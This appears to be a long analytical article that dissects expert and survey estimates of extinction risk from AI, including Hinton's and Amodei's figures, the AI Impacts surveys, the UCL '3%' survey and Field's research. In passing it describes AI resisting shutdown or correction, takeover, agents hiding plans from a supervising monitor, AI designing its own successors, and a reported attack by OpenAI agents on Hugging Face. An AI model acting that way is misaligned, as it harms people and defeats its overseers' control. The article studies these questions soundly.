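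Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but he regards such figures as guesses, and the range is not a scientific result. After Huang complained that the figure was "not grounded on science", Hinton said that he had not been predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He compared it to a bus that nobody would board after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is fair about how people treat such risks, but it assumes that the 10% has some basis and that people lose little by staying off the bus, whereas giving up AI would also mean giving up the medical benefits that Hinton expects from it.

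### Amodei's "25%"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears on the same lists with 25%. Axios reports that in 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but he did not say that everyone would die. In a 2023 podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. He said this included faulty AI models, people or countries misusing AI, and conflicts that AI might provoke.

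Amodei's 25% is his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers much more than extinction. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would certainly count, and a permanent dictatorship might. People can easily mistake the figure for an estimate of extinction. The Axios article lists it just after Hinton's estimate of human extinction and Elon Musk's of "the risk", as examples of the same position. If Amodei gives any weight to these other outcomes, his chance of extinction must be lower than 25%, but we can't calculate how much lower from what he said.

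### Why the numbers on the lists cannot be compared

The table lists the figures with the outcome and period each speaker specified. The entries for Musk, Roman Yampolskiy and LeCun come from the list in Axios' explainer.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years, in news reports |
| Hinton, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None given |
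| Hinton, July 2025 | About 20% | AI destroys everyone | 20 years |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| LeCun | No number | "Doom", less likely than nuclear holocaust | None given |

Amodei's number is higher than Hinton's, but Amodei may well be more optimistic, since his 25% includes many disasters that people would survive. Musk and Hinton seem to agree, and Hinton has said they do, but the list doesn't show whether Musk meant the same outcome. LeCun compares the risk to another that nobody can measure precisely.

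Better definitions would solve only part of the problem. In a 2024 article, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the asteroid's orbit. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count, and there is no accepted theory for calculating its probability. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. Hinton agrees, which is why he talks of gut feelings. But the lack of a reliable number does not show that the danger is small, and it weakens Huang's 0% as much as Yampolskiy's near-certainty.

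### What a layperson can conclude

Hinton, Bengio and Russell have repeatedly warned of catastrophe under their own names and given their reasons, and few people know more about how these systems learn. It is therefore false that no credible expert warns of catastrophe. But LeCun, who knows as much about deep learning as Hinton and Bengio do, rejects the view that a catastrophe is coming, so an accurate account has to name the people who expect one or say "some experts" rather than "the experts".

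Counting the people on each side doesn't help settle the disagreement. Two of the three Turing Award winners are worried, while three of the five experts in the article by Snoswell and colleagues said that AI was not an existential risk. Both groups are tiny, and neither is a random sample. Someone who chose five other experts could easily have reported the opposite majority.

Averaging their estimates is no better, because the result depends almost entirely on whom the reader includes. If Hinton's figure is 15% and LeCun's is practically zero, the average is about 7.5%. Adding Yampolskiy's 99.99% raises it to about 38%, although the reader has learned nothing new about AI. The average also mixes outcomes that the speakers never defined in the same way.

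A layperson can do better by asking what the disagreement is about, because some of it is testable. LeCun expected language models to remain poor at planning, and people can check whether they do. Researchers can test whether his built-in restrictions hold when a machine has something to gain by evading them, and whether Bengio's supervising system detects harmful plans that an agent tries to hide. The results would be a reason to worry more or less, but they would not prove what a machine far more capable than people would do, and the three prize-winners have only arguments about that.

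## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

To show what the field thinks beyond Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, people often quote the statistic that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI driving humanity extinct. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against harmful uses of technology, spread it through *The AI Dilemma*, a talk that their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, released in March 2023. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. A much larger survey the following year supports a more careful version of the claim.

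### The 162 answers behind the claim

In The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, the speaker gives the figure twice and then compares AI to a plane. He or she asks whether listeners would board if half the engineers who made the plane said there was a 10% chance of everyone going down with it.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies (17%), some of them incomplete. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put many of the questions to only some respondents, chosen at random.

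The claim comes from one of these questions, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered said 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a later paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that 162 people answered the question.

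Harris and Raskin's version leaves out "disempowerment", which people might survive. It also treats the people who answered one question as if they were AI researchers in general. Sundin objected that the half consisted of 81 people in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, an article for the online magazine Warp News. He also criticised the historian Yuval Noah Harari for citing "over 700 top academics" in *The New York Times* when fewer than a quarter of the respondents had answered this question.

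Sundin is right about the number, but it weakens the claim less than he suggests. AI Impacts picked the 162 at random from its respondents, so their answers are a fair guide to what the others would have said. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the share of all respondents who would have put the risk at 10% or more was probably between 42% and 58%. Dividing 81 by the 4,271 people contacted and concluding that only 2% of researchers are worried would be a worse mistake, because most of the 4,271 never saw the question.

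The result is odd, however, because a broader question produced a lower estimate. AI Impacts asked another 149 people for the probability of "future AI advances" causing the same outcome, without mentioning control, and their median was 5%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts offered two explanations. The gap could be chance, since different people answered the two questions. Or respondents may have fallen for the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging something more likely when it fits a familiar picture.

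Raskin's television interview with the news anchor Lester Holt included a better version of the statistic. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holt said that "nearly half" of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That matches the answers to a third question, about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Of the 559 people who answered it, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome and 25% gave it no chance.

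### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 on a much larger scale. It tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It sent 20,066 emails, of which 18,459 reached a working address, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those reached. Because payment had raised participation in a pilot, AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. Grace and her co-authors knew of no larger survey of AI researchers at the time. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in October 2025, almost two years after newspapers reported the results from a preprint.

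Nearly all respondents answered two questions on the subject. For the first, they had to assume that a machine able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. All three were about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and none required respondents to assume anything about future machines.

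| Question in 2023 | People who answered | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the 1,321 people saw, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row repeats the question that Harris and Raskin had relied on. Four times as many people answered it as in 2022, and again about half gave 10% or more. Sundin's objection about the small number of answers therefore no longer has much force. But this is the only wording that reaches half, so anyone who quotes it alone has picked the most alarming of the four results. "Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question" is accurate. (One sentence of the paper has "greater than 10%", but its abstract and its chart both have 10% or higher.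 The difference matters because 10% is a popular answer.)

As in 2022, the median was higher for loss of control than for AI in general. The table makes this odd result look less strange. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, had already suggested in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the middle of the group was close to the divide between people who say 5% and people who say 10%. If 49% of a group say 10% or more, the median is likely to be 5%, and if 51% do, it is 10%. In 2023 the shares were 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control, so the second median was twice the first even though the gap between the shares was small enough to be chance.

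Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance had fallen from 48% in 2022 to 38%, so the version of the statistic in Holt's interview is out of date.

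These answers don't show how likely the respondents thought literal extinction was. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that she wanted to include every future that would effectively be the end of humanity. She concedes that shortening the outcome to "extinction" can mislead, since some respondents wrote in other disasters they had in mind, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

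AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results are late. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in July in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that hers "should be out soon". She promised them again in an October FAQ, which was still the newest post on AI Impacts' blog in May 2026. The latest published answers therefore date from October 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that researchers may well have changed their minds in either direction.

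### How one set of answers yields 5%, 16% and "nearly half"

The row with 1,321 answers is the most useful in the table because its question had the plainest wording and was shown to more people than any other extinction question. The median answer was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the mean was 16.2% and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. People have used the median, the mean and the share of answers at 10% or more to write very different headlines about the same researchers.

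Suppose ten researchers give these answers: 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is 16.2%. Four of the ten answers are 10% or higher.

The mean is so much higher than the median because a few people gave very high answers. The last two answers account for 120 of the 162 points. If the person who said 80% had said 30%, the mean would fall to 11.2%, while the median and the share of people who answered 10% or more would stay the same.

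| Measure | Ten invented answers | 1,321 researchers | Headline it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | "Half of AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 5% or more" |
| Mean | 16.2% | 16.2% | "AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 16% on average" |
| Share at 10% or more | 40% | 47% | "Nearly half of AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 10% or more" |

All three headlines are true if "the risk" means extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Extreme estimates have the most influence on the mean, so a reader who sees only that figure might think the typical researcher says 16%, when more than half say less than 10%. The median doesn't reflect how extreme those estimates are, so a reader who sees it alone might not realise that some researchers put the risk above 50%.

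Other headlines misuse the median. Gizmodo reported it as a 5% chance of extinction, as if the researchers had agreed on one estimate. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against a different misreading, that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* discusses a University College London survey in which 3% of researchers named extinction as their main worry, which is a different question from how likely they think extinction is. When IT Brew (2024) asked Grace whether the 5% was good or bad news, she called it "totally bad news".

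Kauk compared the researchers' answers with those of 241 language models, whose median answer was 10% when he asked them the same question in November 2026. The models learned from text that probably includes these surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so their answers do not count as 241 more independent expert opinions.

### The researchers who did not reply

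About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey, so non-response bias could have made the field look more worried than it is. Tom Dietterich, a prominent sceptic and former AAAI president who had signed the 2015 open letter, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because of them.

AI Impacts tried to prevent such bias by describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". However, the invitation linked to past surveys and named some of the organisers, whom some recipients would have recognised. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Of the rest, 95% reached the end, so very few can have quit because of the questions on extinction.

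Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Women, people who worked in industry and people with at least 1,000 citations were all clearly less likely to have taken part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face who ignored her invitation, told Scientific American that such surveys attract junior researchers with less email to answer. But the senior people who did reply had similar views. Among all respondents, 58% thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 5% likely, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 citations or more. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

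The low share of industry staff weakens the plane comparison. Harris and Raskin spoke of the engineers who make the plane, but the respondents were people who had published research papers, and many had no part in building the most powerful AI systems.

People with similar jobs and citation counts can still hold different opinions, so Grace's best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. She excluded everyone who had thought more than a little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The rest had discussed the subject at most a few times and had no obvious reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote a cause. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

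That is good evidence for the 5% median, but the popular claim is about 10%. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%, so if they were overrepresented, they could have raised the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. One table in the paper's appendix shows 71% of these people giving more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, while another shows a median of 5% for people who had "thought more". The two tables cannot both be right if they describe the same group.

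If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply to the survey as everyone else, the 47% it found would correspond to about 31% of the whole field. "Half of AI researchers" would then be badly wrong, but nearly a third would still put the risk at 10% or more. Grace thinks the actual bias is much smaller, though she admits she could have measured it better, for example by paying some people far more than $50 and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

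In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an extremely self-selected group: people who had come to a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk. He and Kestin adapted AI Impacts' question and told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which may have raised the estimates. Even so, the gap suggests that the AI Impacts respondents were very different from a group who had come because they were worried, though it cannot rule out a milder bias.

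Other surveys also had low response rates, but their organisers reached different people or asked different questions. Grace and colleagues report that in a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences as in 2022, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In a separate 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Both results suggest that a large minority of researchers are worried, but not that most expect disaster.

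### Whether the questions create the worry

Dietterich complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts asks many of its questions from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to telling people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not all researchers believe. His objection applies to the question about long-run effects, but not to the three versions of the extinction question, which make no such assumption. Those versions produced higher figures, so the assumption cannot explain the alarming results.

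The wording may also have affected the answers. On the question about long-run effects, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment by itself, the mean was 16.2%. An "extremely bad" outcome would presumably include extinction, so it should be at least as likely, unless respondents expected a weaker AI to destroy humanity. They probably gave "extremely bad" a lower number because they had to leave room for the good and neutral outcomes. This framing effect gives some support to the charge that asking about extinction alone makes it seem more likely.

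Grace and colleagues cite a study that found a much larger framing effect when college-educated members of the public estimated the danger from AI. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers are as easily swayed, a "5%" might mean a tiny chance that they find hard to express.

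Grace doubts it. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also knows of only one study that found the effect, and points out that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. Her first argument is strong against the idea that people were rounding up, but weaker if the examples changed what people believed. In that case, 5% was their sincere answer, and they might have sincerely given a much lower one a minute later.

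Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, and so distracted from more urgent problems. Only one of the three versions of the extinction question mentions a mechanism, which is loss of control. But AI Impacts also asked 1,345 people about 11 possible harms, including biased hiring, inequality and the spread of false information. False information caused the most concern, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Half of the respondents saw questions about such everyday harms before any mention of extinction.

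Some critics distrust the survey because of its funders. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and considers AI a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias in order to introduce some. She adds that her colleagues' opinions vary more than people think and that she has written at length against the argument for extinction. These replies only address motives. It is more reassuring that her team registered its analysis plan before the 2023 survey and published the anonymised answers, so critics can check the arithmetic, though not whether different funders would have chosen different questions.

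### Whether researchers can know the probability

In other parts of the survey, respondents contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group's combined forecast for every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks. AI Impacts also had to discard some answers from 206 people, who had given an event a lower chance of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. Zvi's commentary on the results, *AI Impacts Survey*, called it "a very large survey full of contradictions".

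Grace and colleagues suggest some reasons for the 69-year gap. For instance, only the people asked about tasks had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and only those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. But they also write that when small changes in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the combined answer to a question may not be an accurate guide. Individual estimates must be less accurate still, because they range from 0% to 100% and cannot all be close to the truth.

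AI Impacts also acknowledges that its respondents are experts on AI, not forecasting. Dietterich doubts that most of them carried out a careful risk analysis before answering, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers. The plane comparison is weakest here because aircraft engineers have records of past crashes. Axios notes that a person who says 10% may simply mean they are very uncertain.

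Grace gives two reasons for collecting the guesses anyway. Governments deciding how strictly to regulate AI already rely on some guess about its dangers, and she would prefer them to hear the guesses of thousands of relatively well-informed people. She also recalls that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false.

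Grace's second reason depends only on what researchers believe, so it holds even if every estimate in the survey is worthless as a forecast. The first is harder to accept, because a government might give a number too much weight when thousands of researchers stand behind it. She herself advises treating the results as rough estimates. She and Dietterich have similar views on what should happen next. He wants funding for research to assess each risk carefully, and she thinks such estimates are usually a better reason for urgent analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

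## The claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction

People who think the danger is exaggerated can cite Intelligibberish's headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The number comes from a University College London (UCL) survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. The survey did not measure how many worried about it at all.

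The same people could give both the answers behind the 3% figure and those in the AI Impacts survey without contradicting themselves, even though nearly half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

### How the UCL team arrived at 3%

The UCL team wanted to hear from researchers who seldom appear in the news, because it believed a few technology leaders and famous scientists dominate the public debate. It collected 43,325 papers posted to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, in the categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. Those papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

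O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those emailed, finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number emailed. They believe this is still the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

The sample is broader than AI Impacts', which consisted of authors from six leading venues. It includes scientists from other fields who apply AI in their work and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and another fifth said "somewhat". About 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was only in English, but respondents came from 92 countries, with the largest groups in the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%).

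The 3% comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found it unhelpful, and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three of them. Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

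| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Fewer jobs, or machines replacing workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
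| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |

No single worry dominated. More people complained of hype than of existential risk, and one of those who complained of hype wrote that the public sees AI as an evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Still, the 3.4% that people quote to show that researchers aren't worried represents about 126 of 3,718 people, who put existential risk above all other dangers. The published example of their answers is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which nobody had suggested to the respondent.

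### Why a question about one worry makes every worry look rare

The UCL survey shows how much the format of a question matters. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, they most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But when the same people had to write down one worry, only 4.0% of the answers were about privacy, 1.1% about training data, 1.2% about security, and 0.9% about fraud.

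The contrast with the AI Impacts survey is even sharper, though the two surveys had different respondents. There, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 8.8% of the answers in the UCL survey mentioned misinformation. The reasoning behind the 3% claim would also imply that only 9% of AI researchers worry about misinformation, which is absurd. Bias appeared in 4.5% of the UCL answers. People who quote the 3% often want more attention for biased algorithms, and they would presumably not accept that over 95% of researchers are unconcerned about bias.

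Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and is practically certain that criminals will use it to rob people next year. Asked for one worry, she might well write about the criminals, because that harm is sooner and more certain. AI Impacts would count her among the "nearly half", and UCL would count her among the 97% with some other main worry. A colleague who agrees with her about both probabilities might write "extinction" because it would be so much worse, so the open question would put them in different groups.

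Imagine 100 researchers, 47 of whom put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. If three of those 47 named it as their main worry, the group would match both surveys' results. The other 44 would consider the risk substantial but worry more about something else.

Those 44 are a reason to take the UCL result seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts asked for probabilities as if researchers had privileged knowledge of the future, and that such questions hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. An open question doesn't prompt anyone to think of extinction. If most people who give it a 10% chance don't think of it first, they may hold the belief loosely or have formed it only when someone asked for a number. They may also hold it firmly but find extinction too remote to worry about from day to day. We can't tell which from either survey, because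 neither collected both a probability and a main worry from the same people.

### How "most worried" became "worried"

O'Donovan and colleagues accurately report in their results that 3% of researchers were "most worried" about existential risk. The title of Karanam's article about the survey is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, followed by the answer that the survey "suggests not", which is already too strong. In the text, she is more careful and warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values.

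Intelligibberish dropped the word "most". The same article later cites Severin Field's survey, in which more than three quarters of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field surveyed different people, but it is hard to see how that result and the headline could both be true of the profession.

The UCL team's data also can't support its description of the 3% as "a corrective to the 'AI safety' focus on long-term, speculative risks". The figure does correct news coverage that presents extinction as the main fear of AI researchers. But the number of people who name a danger first doesn't measure how likely or how bad the danger is. The team criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as authorities on the future, and by that reasoning researchers' worries are no better a guide to which risks are real than their probability estimates.

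### The upper limit if related worries are included

Someone who fears that people will lose control of AI might not use the word "extinction". The UCL team put such answers into several categories. Besides existential risk (3.4%) and alignment and control (4.0%), there were categories for the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears that AI is unsafe (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together they make:

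3.4% + 4.0% + 2.0% + 1.6% + 1.0% = 12.0%

This is an upper limit, because a single answer, such as "we will lose control of a superintelligence and it will kill us", might be counted in three categories. The lower limit is 4.0%, the size of the largest category. It would be correct only if everyone in the other four categories was also in the largest one.

The true figure is probably closer to the top of the range. The team reports that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of four categories about how people use AI. The percentages for those four add up to 26.8%, so overlap removed only about two points, or 7% of the total. The same proportion would reduce 12.0% to about 11%. Answers about extinction and control may overlap more, as the two subjects often come up in the same sentence.

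Some of these answers weren't about disaster. The team's example for the category on superintelligent systems is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which barely expresses worry. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The disempowerment category includes the loss of meaning in life when machines do the work.

The sum could also miss some people who feared a catastrophe. A researcher who worried mainly about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon was probably counted under malicious use, along with one who was thinking of fake reviews. Karanam notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a particular case, so nobody can separate these two kinds of answer. At most 12.0% therefore named the dangers of advanced or uncontrolled AI, but more may have had mass death in mind.

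Even with the highest figure, at least 88% of the answers were about something else. As a group, the researchers who replied in 2024 did not fear extinction more than any other effect of AI.

### What researchers said about risks and benefits

Researchers' answers to the closed questions were generally positive about AI. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues caution against reading such comparisons too precisely, because one survey was international and the other British.

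The 87% can mislead as easily as the 3%, because it combines people who see more benefit than risk with people who see equal amounts of both. Someone in the second group could expect enormous benefits and equally enormous risks. Many AI scientists seem to think this way. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Luye Bao and two co-authors that sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 40.9%, saw a great deal of both, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive.

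Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected AI to become. Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side, though the survey did not define AGI. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This makes sense, since people who doubt that AGI will be built have little reason to fear it and can reasonably resent the publicity it gets.

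Yet the people who believed in AGI were more likely to want fast development and to see more benefits than risks overall (Tech Brew, 2025). Expecting powerful AI can make a person both more hopeful and more afraid, and the 5% who named existential risk or alignment were a small part of the group that expected it.

Researchers can expect AGI eventually without expecting it to come from today's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the AI society AAAI, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

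Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and they complained of hype more often (7%, compared with 4% elsewhere). But the share who named existential risk first was about the same in industry and in universities. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that this fear comes from company staff who want their products to sound powerful, or that company staff hide it to protect their employers.

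### Who did not answer, and when the others did

The response rate is a greater problem for the UCL survey than for the AI Impacts survey, which heard from 15% of the people it reached. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection and say that people interested in questions like theirs are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. They cannot say whether this raised or lowered the 3% figure. Researchers anxious about extinction might have been keen to reply, but so might those who were tired of hearing about it and could use the open question to complain.

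A modest response bias would not make either slogan true. If people whose main worry was existential risk had been half as likely to reply as everyone else, the 3.4% would correspond to about 6.6% of the field, which is still a small minority but more than zero.

The paper came out in March 2026, but researchers answered its survey in the summer of 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A journalist who writes in late 2026 that 3% of AI researchers "are" most worried about extinction is describing opinions from before the attack. AI Impacts' survey has the same problem, since its figures are even older.

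### Field's survey and the link between familiarity and concern

Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts suggests that so few researchers may put extinction first because many had never studied the arguments. He invited 1,090 people who had worked for at least a year at postgraduate level in a role related to machine learning or had at least one paper accepted by a journal or conference. He took most of the names from the author lists of machine-learning papers. He asked respondents for their opinions, and also how well they knew particular ideas from AI safety and which objections they found convincing.

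Their answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster think AI does what its users and designers make it do, so safety is largely a matter of good engineering and sensible use. People in the second expect advanced systems to pursue their own goals and perhaps resist correction. The division resembles the dispute between Samuel and Wiener. It also matches the UCL answers, where worries about what people do with AI far outnumbered worries about what AI might do by itself.

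The least concerned people in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. Field infers that anyone explaining AI safety to researchers should begin with the basic concepts. Here Field assumes that learning the concepts makes people more concerned.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some AI researchers don't worry about extinction. Someone who has never met the argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off may be rejecting a film plot rather than that argument. David Krueger recalls that colleagues in Montreal dismissed the subject without having thought about it, which fits this explanation.

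The link could equally arise if nobody changed their mind. Say 20 of 100 researchers are worried about AI from the start and 80 are not. Half of the worried ones read about AI safety, and so does one in ten of the others. Of the 18 readers, 10 are worried, or 56%. Of the 82 who read nothing, 10 are worried, or 12%. In a survey, people who know the concepts would be more than four times as likely to be concerned, although reading had no effect on anybody.

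Terms such as "instrumental convergence" make this more likely, because people who already take the danger seriously coined them and use them most. An astronomer may be unable to define a "grand trine", a pattern in astrological charts, but that isn't evidence for astrology. AI safety differs from astrology in producing experiments that others can check, but a vocabulary test set by one side still can't show which side is better informed.

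In AI Impacts' much larger survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject also gave higher estimates than those who hadn't. This makes the link more believable but doesn't explain it. To separate the effect of knowledge from self-selection, someone would have to choose researchers at random, have half of them study the best arguments on both sides, and compare the two halves afterwards. Kestin and Soares did question the same people before and after a talk, but those people had chosen to attend, and the speaker argued for one side.

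### Polls and interviews with selected groups

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, polled people due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The 25% is five times the 5% median among AI Impacts' respondents.

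That 25% comes from attendees of a summit on existential security, so it isn't a fair measure of what "AI experts" think. People who attend such a summit have mostly decided already that existential risk is high enough to justify a career working on it. When a reader of the results objected that the group was heavily selected for shared beliefs, one of the poll's defenders agreed that this was fair for an event of that kind. Some participants had also read the agenda and the recommended memos before they answered. The published result is for extinction or disempowerment and doesn't name AI as the cause, so it may include nuclear war and engineered diseases.

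It would also be wrong to dismiss the poll. Its respondents work on the problem and have probably spent more time on the arguments than almost anyone in the UCL sample, and they do not regard disaster as certain. Half of them put the probability at 25% or lower. But the poll has the same problem as Field's survey, because people who spend time on the arguments tend to be those already inclined to believe them.

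Field also interviewed 25 AI researchers for a study published in March 2026. In a later summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that researchers at leading AI companies worry most about automating "their own" job. They are worried about recursive self-improvement, the process Good described in 1965, in which AI systems design ever more powerful successors. Some of these companies now publicly say they are pursuing it, though many researchers still reject the idea that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

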